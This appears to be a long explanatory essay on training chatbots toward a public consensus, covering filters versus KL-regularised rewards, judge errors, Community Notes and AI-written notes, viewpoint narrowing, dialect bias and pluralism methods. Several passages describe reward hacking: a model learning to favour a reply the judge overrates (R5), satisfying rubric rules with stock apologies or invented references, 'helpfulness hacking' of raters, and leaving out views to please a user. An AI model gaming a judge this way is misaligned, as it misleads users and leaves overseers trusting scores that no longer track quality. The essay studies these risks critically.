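A filter with a threshold of 50% blocks R4. If the system then tries again until a reply passes, R4's 10% is divided among the other three in proportion to their original shares, so R1 rises to 44%, R2 to 33% and R3 to 22%. The system could instead replace R4 with a standard refusal, and the woman would then get no advice one time in ten. But a refusal is also a reply, and the public might find it even less acceptable than R4.

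Training works differently. Let π0(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y, and π(y) the probability after training. The reward is r(y), and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training looks for the probabilities that make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y)/π0(y))

Both averages are over the replies that the trained model gives. The second average measures how far the model has drifted. It is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. To find the best probabilities, consider this candidate, in which exp(z) means e to the power z:

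π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of the reward, the quantity to maximise becomes:

β ln Z − β × average of ln(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term is fixed. The average in the second term measures the drift from π*, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. Therefore, π* gives the best possible probabilities.

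The formula shows that a reward changes the odds between every pair of replies with different scores, including pairs that the public accepts. If the reward is the acceptability share and β is 0.1, a lead of 10 percentage points multiplies a reply's odds against its rival by about 2.7. R1 starts out twice as likely as R3, but its lead of 16 points makes it about ten times as likely after training. The full results for several values of β are:

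| Reply | Before | 50% filter | Reward, β = 1 | Reward, β = 0.1 | Reward, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (70% accept) | 40% | 44% | 42% | 49% | 15% |
| R2 (72%) | 30% | 33% | 32% | 45% | 85% |
| R3 (54%) | 20% | 22% | 18% | 5% | almost 0 |
| R4 (30.5%) | 10% | 0 | 7% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

When β is 0.1, R3 falls to about 5%, although a majority accepts it. Weaker training would keep R3 more common, but the chatbot would still give R4 fairly often. No value of β avoids this trade-off, because any reward strong enough to push R4 below 1% also pushes R3 below 9%. With very strong training, the chatbot almost always recommends the care home because of a two-point lead over R1.

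The developer can avoid this with a flat reward of 1 for every reply inside the region and 0 for every reply outside it. The formula then multiplies the probabilities of R1, R2 and R3 by the same number, so they stay in the proportions 4 to 3 to 2. With β at 0.1, that number is about 22,000 and R4 practically disappears, so the trained model gives the same mixture of replies as the filtered one. The loss of R3 therefore comes from rewarding popularity rather than from training itself.

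Real training only approximates this result. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. A model that learns to avoid R3 may also mention family duty less often in conversations that the public was never asked about.

### Errors near the boundary

In practice the judge has to estimate acceptability shares. Suppose its estimates are right on average and typically miss by about 5 percentage points. R3's true share is 54%, so the judge will put it below the 50% threshold about one time in five. A filter then removes R3 completely because of a small error. A flat reward has the same problem, and the model keeps what it learned from the mistake. Errors in the other direction let through replies that most people reject.

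A reward based on the share has no threshold, so an error has a more gradual effect. After training with β at 0.1, R3's probability is about 3% if the judge estimates its share at 49%, and about 8% if the judge estimates it at 59%. But these errors affect every reply, including ones far from the boundary.

Developers might try to soften the threshold by letting the reward rise gradually from 0 at 45% acceptance to 1 at 55%. R3 would then earn 0.9, while R1 and R2 would earn 1. With β at 0.1, this small difference cuts R3's probability to about 10%. To avoid this, developers would need a larger β or a reward that reaches 1 at an acceptance level below R3's.

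A filter can also block a lot of acceptable text even if it is usually right. If 200 of 10,000 responses fall outside the region, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will block 190 unacceptable responses and 490 acceptable ones. 72% of what it blocks should have passed, because acceptable responses are much more common. A developer would have trouble noticing this, because users never see the blocked responses and so can't object to losing them. Showing people a random sample of the blocked responses would reveal the problem.

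### Pleasing the judge instead of the public

Training creates a further problem, because it favours responses that the judge overrates. Imagine a fifth reply, R5, which sounds sympathetic and balanced but ends by telling the woman to stop visiting her father. The judge gives too much weight to tone and estimates that 90% of people would accept it, when only 40% would. The original model gives R5 just 1% of the time, and gives the other four replies in the same proportions as before. If the reward is the judge's estimate, training has these effects:

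| | Probability of R5 | Average acceptance estimated by the judge | True average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 64% | 63% |
| β = 0.1 | 8% | 72% | 67% |
| β = 0.05 | 39% | 78% | 59% |
| β = 0.02 | 99% | 90% | 40% |

Mild training helps, because it also makes R3 and R4 less common. With stronger training, the chatbot gives R5 more and more often, and the public accepts its replies less than it did at the start. The judge's estimates rise throughout, so a developer who looked only at them would think training was going well.

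A filter that used the same faulty judge would let R5 through, but the chatbot would still give it only about 1% of the time. A flat reward would have the same effect here, since R5 would earn no more than R1. A flat reward protects less on prompts where the original model rarely writes an acceptable reply, because a reply that wrongly passes may then be the easiest way to earn the reward.

A model could plausibly exploit the scores in *Chain of Alignment*. Under one rule, a response should acknowledge a user's distress immediately, and a stock apology might satisfy it. Another rule calls for vetted studies or websites, so a model might score well with an invented reference if the grader didn't check it. Konya and colleagues tested the scores on responses from models that hadn't been trained on them, so the correlation of 0.841 doesn't show how reliable the scores would be if a model were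 trained to raise them.

Scott and Roberts' work with Reddit votes suggests that this danger is real, because a reward model that predicted votes better was less useful for training. The obvious remedy is to collect new human judgements of the trained model's responses, and to stop training when the judge's scores keep improving but the human judgements don't. Chatbot conversations are usually private, so developers would have to pay people for these judgements. Community Notes, a public fact-checking programme, gets them from volunteers.

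### How Community Notes measures agreement

Community Notes started in 2021 on the social network X, then called Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Nobody tells the system who usually disagrees. It works this out from the ratings by matrix factorisation, a technique that streaming services use to predict which films a customer will like. Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, explain that the algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints and the notes' appeal at the same time. The full formula, as Li, De and colleagues (2025) give it in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, predicts user u's rating of note n as:

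rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i(u) is the user's generosity. The numbers f(u) and f(n) describe the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit the ratings people gave. The note's helpfulness score is i(n), its appeal after the algorithm has allowed for viewpoint.

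Suppose 80% of raters are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and 20% are on the right, with a viewpoint of 1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, μ is 0.5, and everyone is equally generous. Two notes get these results:

| | Left finds it helpful | Right finds it helpful | Overall | i(n) | f(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Note Q | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.1 | −0.4 |

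Note Q would win a simple vote, but the algorithm attributes much of its support to the left's preference for left-leaning notes. Note P gets a much higher helpfulness score. The number of raters on the left doesn't help Note Q, because in this example i(n) depends only on the midpoint between the two sides.

That is different from looking at the less supportive side. A note that 100% of the left and 60% of the right found helpful would have the same score as Note P. X's actual system has a further safeguard against one-sided notes. It holds back a note whose early ratings split sharply along ideological lines, even if most raters like it, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the US think tank R Street.

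In practice, the viewpoint numbers correspond closely to the political left and right, which suits a fact-checking programme. They would suit the woman's question less well if the main disagreement were between generations or religions, because a single political scale might miss it.

### Turning the helpfulness score into a reward

Li and colleagues propose using this score to train language models to write notes, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a new note. The system would calculate the note's expected i(n) from these predictions and use it as the reward. The paper proposes the method but doesn't report any training. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a method that rewards a model on the basis of scientific citations.)

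A reward that keeps rising with expected agreement would favour the notes that bridge divides best over those that do it well enough. Li and colleagues worry that models would settle on a single, "optimally inoffensive" style and crowd out more expressive human writing. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach. Capping the reward once a note is likely to qualify for display should also help, for the same reason that a flat reward preserved R3.

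Li and colleagues also fear "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate. This is the problem in R5, except that the model would mislead the public as well as the judge. More human ratings wouldn't solve it, because the ratings would be wrong. They suggest having one AI system criticize a note and another defend it, so that raters can see its weaknesses.

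They also warn that AI systems could produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate, and that human writers might lose interest. Their main safeguard is that only people would rate notes, so a predicted score could be used to train a model but couldn't get a note displayed.

### AI-written notes in practice

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who are part of the Community Notes team, run the largest of these writers and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). The writer uses two versions of the language model Grok, one of which they trained further on Community Notes data. They say this training drew on what people had previously found helpful, but they don't say exactly how, so it may or may not resemble RLCF.

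In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those judged helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. These figures cover the whole system, which also includes an ordinary version of Grok and several filters, so they don't show how much the extra training helped.

Other studies comparing AI notes with human ones have had mixed results. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes qualified for display between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of posts, because people can write about any post, while AI systems have to choose from posts that users have already questioned. X also lets the more successful systems submit more notes.

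*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares AI and human notes on the same posts. The AI system, which hadn't been trained on Community Notes data, published 1,614 notes over three months. Of these, 13.1% qualified for display, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. However, the AI notes usually arrived later and attracted fewer ratings, and X's algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on average (0.21 compared with 0.18).

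Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes earned better ratings than human notes across the political spectrum. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters both scored AI notes about 0.10 higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. AI notes cited mainstream news outlets more often, which may have appealed less to right-leaning raters, although the study didn't test this.

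Raters' most common objection to AI notes was that they weren't needed. In R Street's data, raters gave this reason in 50.6% of their unhelpful ratings for AI notes and 42.4% of those for human notes. Some AI notes corrected jokes. The facts in such a note may all be right even though its writer misunderstood the post. A chatbot's developer could face a similar problem, because people can find advice acceptable in itself and still think the chatbot shouldn't have offered it.

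Miller and colleagues' system also shows that a filter can discard posts that would benefit from a note. X's largest feed of questioned posts contained 682,889 posts that month, and a model trained on past results passed only 17.1% of them to the AI writers. The full feed included 73.4% of the posts on which a human note had proved helpful, and the filtered feed included 55.8%, so the filter discarded about a quarter of those in the feed. That loss may be acceptable given how much work the filter saved. The loss is measurable only because human volunteers had written notes on the discarded posts.

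Later filters are harder to check because volunteers never rated the rejected drafts, so nobody knows how many they would have liked. The AI writers drafted notes for 76,787 posts from this feed, but the filters allowed notes on only 8,981. About 10% of those posts ended up with a helpful AI note.

Another model deletes notes that it expects to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, although a note effectively needs ten to earn a helpful verdict. This saves volunteers' time, but it means that a prediction of the public's verdict sometimes replaces the verdict, despite the principle that people decide which notes X displays.

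There is little sign so far that AI has driven human writers away. R Street counted about 54,000 to 70,000 human notes a month, with no clear decline. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean volunteers were satisfied with the AI's version, but some may have stopped trying to compete with it.

None of these studies checked whether the AI notes were true, so they can't show whether helpfulness hacking is happening. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. Li and Bakker found that AI notes cited somewhat more reliable sources than human notes did, but a note can misrepresent a reliable source, and raters who don't follow the link may not notice.

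## How a majority's boundary can narrow what a model says

Few people would miss a reply like the one telling the woman to stop wasting her life on her father, but a boundary drawn by a majority could also remove views that many people hold. A chatbot might refuse to argue that a daughter should take her father in, even when a user asks it to. It might also answer the woman's question without mentioning that anyone believes this. A filter might also block an acceptable reply because it contains words or grammar that the filter has wrongly learned to treat as offensive. Users notice a refusal, but they can't easily tell when a chatbot has left out a view or a filter has blocked a reply.

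### Views a model won't voice

In *POW* (Political Overton Windows), Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) tested how extreme a political position 28 models would argue for when told to. They used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on one scale from economic left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model wrote a short essay on every statement, first without a role and then in eight extreme roles, such as a right-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how strongly each essay agreed with the statement. Its judgments matched the researchers' own about 90% of the time on the 248 essays that both judged.

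The ratings gave each role a position on the political map, and the model's window is the area those positions enclose. A model that argues every role faithfully covers much of the map, while one that refuses, or writes a balanced essay whatever the role, stays close to a single point. The results table leaves out one of the 28 models, Claude 3 Opus. The others covered these percentages of the map:

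| Provider | Models | Smallest window | Largest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 3 | 12.2% | 51.8% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Cohere | 3 | 5.5% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 0.9% | 53.5% |
| Google | 5 | 14.7% | 67.5% |
| Meta | 3 | 1.7% | 50.6% |
| Mistral AI | 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 23.6% | 62.5% |

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe DeepSeek's models as very restrictive and Google's Gemini models as the most expansive. But models from the same provider often differed as much as models from different providers. DeepSeek-R1 covered 1.3% of the map, while OpenThinker, which the researchers list under DeepSeek, covered 53.5%. Most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for combining free markets with social liberty. When they were not given a role to play, most leaned left and liberal.

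A weak model may have a small window because it is bad at playing a role. Newer models generally had larger windows. The window grew from 1.7% for Meta's Llama 2 to 50.6% for Llama 4, and from 23.6% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to 62.5% for GPT-5 mini. Over the same period, the models' default opinions tended to move further left. A model can therefore have a strong default opinion and still argue for many others on request.

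### Views a model leaves out

Most users don't ask for a particular political role, so they get the default answer. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a test called OvertonBench to measure how many viewpoints such answers represent in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,209 people in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three of 60 questions, then read eight models' answers to the same questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their own perspective. Participants also voted on at least ten opinions written by others.

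Software sorted the people who had answered each question into groups that voted alike. It tried different numbers of groups and kept the one that separated people most clearly. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and an answer covers that viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The score for an answer is:

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

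A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to own guns. An answer that covered only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a version that weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, and the same answer would score 0.66 on that version.

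The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, averaged over all 60 questions. The weighted scores averaged 0.48, compared with 0.39 unweighted, so the answers covered common views somewhat more often than rare ones. DeepSeek V3 scored highest overall but lowest on the 15 political questions, where OpenAI's o4-mini came first.

An answer that mentions a view in one sentence may well earn only a 3 from the people who hold it, so a score of 0.39 doesn't mean that models suppress 61% of opinions. Each question had only about 60 respondents, so the result for a viewpoint held by 5% of them depends on about three people's ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also didn't test a carefully written human answer, which would have shown how high a score is realistic.

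The score rises to 0.69 if a viewpoint counts as covered whenever any of the eight models covers it. Some of that increase is luck, because a small group has eight chances to give a high average. But if all the models had omitted the same views, pooling their answers would have added little. Other models included much of what any one model left out, which doesn't look like the effect of a single boundary they all share.

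Asking a model to be neutral may not broaden what it says. An earlier study ranked o4-mini as the second most politically slanted model on its list, yet in OvertonBench, people with different opinions felt best represented by o4-mini's answers to political questions. An answer can avoid taking sides by saying very little about any of them, and across the models, answers that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41).

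Models also leave out views to please the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) split people's free-form responses to subjective questions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer included. Answers included a smaller share of the claims when the model had information about the user's beliefs. If the woman mentions that she feels guilty about the care home, the chatbot may leave out the arguments for it, whatever the public thinks of them.

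### Dialects and topics that filters misread

A filter can block text that its public would have accepted, and researchers have studied this most closely for African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, reports a 2019 finding that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in the dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias that year in classifiers trained on five different sets of tweets. A filter can also learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse if the name appears mostly in abusive training examples. In another study in the review, a widely used scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

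Early attempts to make language models less offensive passed this bias on. Developers "detoxified" a model by using a toxicity classifier to steer its training or its output. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxified models became worse at both understanding and producing minority dialects. Speakers of those dialects would have to switch to standard English to get good answers. The paper also cites Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) confirmed that the damage was uneven. Its model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English, a dialect that made up just 0.07% of its training documents, and detoxification widened the gap.

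Those models are obsolete, but the bias has also appeared in newer systems. In an example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a speaker says "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of six models rated "I'm going to stay in my room" as a more likely continuation than "Imma stay in my room". *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found reward models were about 4% less accurate on average for text in African American English and often gave it lower scores. A model trained on such a reward would learn to avoid the dialect even if nobody had objected to it.

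*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested whether unfamiliar spelling, rather than prejudice against a dialect, could explain these errors. It compared how the safety filters of image generators responded to prompts rewritten in a dialect and to prompts with typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount. Typing errors made hardly any difference, but some dialects substantially changed the filters' decisions. Indian English, which also departs from standard American grammar, had almost no effect. The filters had apparently learned to associate particular dialects with toxicity.

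Most of these errors come from classifiers, and a developer could correct them by collecting better marks. A majority rule can produce the same result without any error. Suppose 12% of a country speaks a dialect, and a harmless reply written in it is acceptable to 95% of its speakers but only 60% of everyone else. The overall share is 64%, so a filter that correctly applies the public's judgement with a two-thirds threshold would block the reply.

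### Did training for agreement cause the narrowing?

None of these studies shows that a consensus reward narrows a model. Developers trained the models in OvertonBench and *POW* in many different ways, and neither study measured the same models before that training. A low score could come from the original training text, the examples a model imitated, its reward or a tendency to write short answers.

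Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the original Llama 2 with its chatbot version by collecting several answers from each to controversial questions and requests for advice. The chatbot's answers were much more similar to one another. On the controversial questions, they were also longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37. The original model usually answered yes or no, while the chatbot more often presented both sides. On the requests for advice, the content that the chatbot left out was mostly unhelpful, such as stray computer code. Lake and colleagues conclude that the apparent loss of diversity comes largely from removing poor answers and merging several views into one longer answer.

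This is a good reason not to treat similar answers as proof of suppressed views, since answers that all give both sides will resemble one another. But the test had limited power to detect missing minority views. Its controversial questions had yes/no answers, so covering both counted as full coverage even if people hold six positions. GPT-4 decided which content was helpful, and it may have undervalued unusual opinions. The tested model was also small and is now old.

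Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied when in training a model's answers lose variety. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish intermediate versions. For each prompt they collected 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One version lost 62% of its original variety when it learned to imitate worked solutions from just two other models. Another, which learned from a broader set of examples, lost 38% during imitation and another 23% when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Models trained only with a reward, without imitation, kept 93%.

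Most of the loss of variety therefore came from the examples a model copied. This doesn't show that a consensus reward would preserve variety, because the reward-only models were mostly learning mathematics, coding and following instructions, which didn't involve public opinion. On prompts from the PRISM dataset, many of which concern values, the version with two teachers lost 78% of its variety. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, which could mean that it retained several opinions or was simply inconsistent. The other version's answers contradicted one another less, so its opinions had probably converged too.

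Karouzos and colleagues also checked how much of the loss came from removing wrong answers. When they counted only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 38% on one coding test. Nobody can make the same calculation for the woman's question, because it has no agreed list of correct answers.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that bears more directly on the question. The researchers trained models on everyday decisions that set one cultural value against another, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. Each question offered two reasonable actions. For each of six such divides, they trained one copy of each model to always favour one side and another copy to always favour the other. They left all questions about work and family out of the training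 to see whether the effect spread to them.

As training went on, models given no instructions about values increasingly chose the favoured side, including on work and family questions and when they answered in their own words. They also became harder to steer. Before training, a model asked to answer from the opposing side almost always did so, but after enough training it often gave the favoured answer anyway. This happened with imitation, RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model made the models even harder to steer.

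Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still recognise which answer matched the opposing view but refused to give it, or could no longer recognise it. In most cases, the models could no longer recognise it. Extra training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default opinions mostly unchanged. Some of the small windows in *POW* could have a similar cause, although nobody has checked.

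*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the mix of examples instead. When a small Llama model imitated answers favouring the Republican side, its agreement with the Democratic side was 0%, compared with 98% for answers favouring the Democratic side and 51% for an equal mixture. Imitation reproduced the balance of the examples in this case, but a reward can exaggerate even a small lead, as it did for R2, the care home reply. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that developers usually set the drift penalty, β, between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, if 60% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally common before training, training can make the model give that answer about 98% of the time.

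There is good evidence that training on a one-sided signal narrows what a model says. A reward that rises with the share of people who find a reply acceptable becomes one-sided wherever the same majority keeps winning. The evidence doesn't apply in the same way to a flat reward for every acceptable reply, because that reward doesn't change the balance between those replies. None of these experiments trained a model on measured acceptability shares, so the size of the effect in a real consensus system is unknown.

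### A possible feedback loop

A boundary learned from people's views could change those views. Suppose a chatbot stops giving R3, the reply that a daughter should take her father in, because other replies score higher. Users come across the idea less often, and some begin to find it strange. If 54% accept it now, and 5% of its supporters change their minds before each new survey, support falls to 51.3% and then to 48.7%. A filter with a 50% threshold would then block R3, even though nobody had argued against it.

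The loop occurs only if chatbots influence what people express, that influence reaches their judgements of what is acceptable, and developers train later models on those judgements. Most of the evidence is for the influence on expression. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with trained chatbots produced less varied content, and another in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had less distinct ideas. Gârbacea cites an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues in which extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

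A model's wording can make an essay more neutral without changing the writer's opinion. Even a real change of opinion wouldn't necessarily change what the writer thinks a chatbot may say. People can also react against a view they hear too often. A direct test would randomly assign people to use a narrow chatbot, a broad one or none for several months, then ask them all to mark the same replies. Until someone runs such a test, the loop is plausible but unproven. Developers could guard against it by surveying people who rarely use chatbots and comparing their marks with those of heavy users.

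### Rewarding a model for covering more views

A different reward might restore views that training removes. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains a model to list distinct perspectives on a question and then summarise them for the user. Each training question comes with a list of reference perspectives. A program matches each perspective in the response with at most one on the list, so that repeating a point in different words doesn't count twice. The response earns up to 1.5 points for the fraction of the list it covers, up to 0.3 for the fraction of its own perspectives that are distinct, and up to 0.2 for following the required format.

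After training, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.428 on an adjusted version of OvertonBench. Before training, it scored 0.337 even when explicitly asked for several perspectives. GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, scored 0.441 with the same request and no special training, so a good instruction to a strong model may achieve as much as training a weaker one.

An AI judge gave these scores, so they aren't comparable with the human scores of 0.35 to 0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had also tried an AI judge and found that it ranked most models much as people did. But it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.33 on the political questions, compared with 0.23 from people's ratings. It also predicted an individual's rating only slightly better than that person's average rating of the other models' answers did.

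When the model was rewarded for coverage without points for distinctness, it padded its responses to match more of the list, and they kept getting longer. When the researchers gave distinctness more weight, coverage fell. ChatGPT wrote the reference perspectives and people only reviewed them, so the model may be learning ChatGPT's account of what people think. The paper acknowledges that the perspectives may lean towards the values of majority groups, and a perspective missing from the list adds nothing to the coverage reward.

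Users may not want this kind of answer either. The woman asked for advice, and a summary of five perspectives could leave her no better off. The same format would suit her much better for a question about tax policy, where she isn't about to act on the answer.

### Covering false or harmful views

Wider coverage can also make views seem more credible than they are. If a chatbot lists the claim that vaccines cause autism beside the medical evidence, some readers will conclude that experts are divided. Sorensen and colleagues, who proposed Overton pluralism, warn that a badly defined window could produce false balance.

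*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring a second quantity alongside coverage. Validity is the fraction of the perspectives in an answer that people actually support or regard as defensible:

validity = supported perspectives in the answer / all perspectives in the answer

Suppose people hold five defensible views on a question. One answer presents four of them, and another presents the same four plus four invented ones. Both answers have a coverage of 0.8, but the first has a validity of 1 and the second 0.5. The reward in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning* would treat them alike if the invented views were distinct and correctly formatted, because it has no penalty for views that match nothing on its list. A developer could add such a penalty, but it would also lower the score of an answer that included a real minority view missing from the list.

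Checking validity excludes invented views but not popular falsehoods. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can qualify through popular support alone, so the claim about vaccines might count as reasonable if a fifth of the public believed it. A stricter rule would let popular support qualify an answer about values but require evidence for a factual claim. Someone would then have to separate facts from values in the many disputes that mix them, such as the care home question, which involves both the facts of how residents fare and a value judgment about what a daughter owes her father.

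Defenders of wider coverage reply that describing a view doesn't mean endorsing it. A chatbot can report that some people believe God forbids leaving a parent to strangers, explain why they do, and add that most people disagree. Leaving the view out won't make its supporters give it up, and it deprives everyone else of the chance to examine it, a point John Stuart Mill made. This reply is strongest for moral and religious views, and weaker for instructions or threats, where repeating the content is itself harmful, and for factual errors that readers remember better than the correction. Coverage scores can't settle the matter because they measure whether people feel represented, not what readers end up believing.

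### Dividing the answers among groups

Overton pluralism puts several views into one answer. Other methods let each answer take a position but change how often each position appears. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximise, over all possible policies, the lowest value among groups of the average of r(g,y)

Here r(g,y) is group g's reward for reply y, and a policy is the model's probability of giving each reply. In the three-group example, a model trained this way would always give R1, the careful reply, because 70% of every group accepts it. This protects the smaller groups but doesn't make the model's answers more varied.

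The objectives differ more when no such compromise exists. Suppose R1 isn't available, and everyone's favourite is the reply that their group accepts most: R2, the care home, for group A; R3, the daughter's duty, for B; and R4, God's command, for C. If we ignore the drift penalty, the objectives lead to these results:

| Objective | How often the model gives R2, R3, R4 | Acceptance in A | In B | In C | Overall |
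|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share | 100%, 0%, 0% | 95% | 40% | 30% | 72% |
| In proportion to first choices | 60%, 30%, 10% | 70% | 54% | 46% | 62% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 41%, 36%, 23% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Each group gets its favourite | 60%, 30%, 10% | 95% | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Protecting the worst-off group equalises acceptance but makes everyone else worse off. Almost a quarter of the answers would be R4, which seven in ten people reject. Kim and colleagues point out the further drawback that these methods usually require knowing which group each rater belongs to. Poole-Dayan and colleagues add that MaxMin-RLHF's developers didn't test whether it made answers more representative.

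Kim and colleagues' method is designed to produce the proportional result, and it doesn't need group labels because it estimates first choices from comparisons. Besides the film rankings, they tested it on a small language model that answered questions about favourite colours for 1,000 simulated raters. With ordinary DPO training, the model's answers beat the original model's 86% of the time, but some raters' favourite colours almost never appeared. With proportional training, the win rate fell to 62%, but every favourite colour appeared at a rate equal to at least about 9% of its share of raters. On more realistic prompts, proportional training lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point. It raised that minimum from about 38% to 50% where raters differed over style, but only from about 13% to 14% where they differed over level of expertise.

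The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with 30% of the raters can't push its favourite above 65% of answers, however it lies, whereas ordinary RLHF has no such limit. The drawback for individual users is that the proportions apply across thousands of conversations. The woman has only one, so her advice would depend on a random draw.

Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer choose what proportion of answers should express each perspective. Training then maximises the reward while keeping the mix close to that target. In theory, this changes how often each perspective appears while still favouring the highest-reward answers within each one. In their experiments, the method improved the reward on one cultural divide and moved the model's default answers on another closer to the target. The method depends on someone setting the target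 and on an AI judge recognising which perspective an answer expresses.

### Personal answers within shared limits

The last row of the table uses the same mix of replies as the proportional rule but gives each reply to the people who want it, which raises overall acceptance from 62% to 94%. Gârbacea's case for personalised models depends on this kind of gain. She cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15–30% better than ordinary ones, but doing well on personalised tasks is different from serving users well on contested questions.

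She would let models adapt freely to a user's preferred style, length and level of expertise. On value-laden subjects, she would require safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Factual accuracy and protection from serious harm would stay the same for everyone. A consensus region could set part of that outer limit. If it required support from half the population, it would exclude R4, and group C would get R3 instead, which 60% of the group accepts. Overall acceptance would still be 90%, but a tenth of the country would lose the reply it wanted most. Even a generous limit therefore lets the majority decide which minority views are available.

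Gârbacea lists several dangers of personalisation. A system has to collect or infer private information to learn a user's values and weaknesses, and it can use that knowledge to manipulate the user. It may also entrench people's opinions by never challenging them. Mundada and colleagues' results suggest that this already happens, since models gave fewer perspectives when they had information about a user's beliefs. Gârbacea replies that developers can require a minimum diversity of views, and that many users don't want to hear only opinions they already hold. She also argues that a single model for everyone influences people too, by making them more alike.

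Her proposal depends on a model that can still express the view a user asks for. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training weakens this ability, so a developer who trains a model hard on the majority's favourite answers can't count on personal settings to bring back other views. The extra recognition training might restore some of the lost ability. Otherwise, the developer would have to preserve the range of views during training and apply the shared limit afterwards, as a filter.

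## Whether agreement gives the boundary moral weight or authority

A developer that keeps a chatbot from giving a certain reply could argue that most people reject the reply and that so many people are probably right. It could also argue that the public is entitled to decide, even if it is wrong. These arguments need different support, because being right is separate from having the authority to decide. Your neighbours may be right about whom you should marry, but they still have no say in it. A parliament has the right to pass laws even if they turn out to be foolish.

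### When a large majority is likely to be right

The classic argument for trusting a crowd is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

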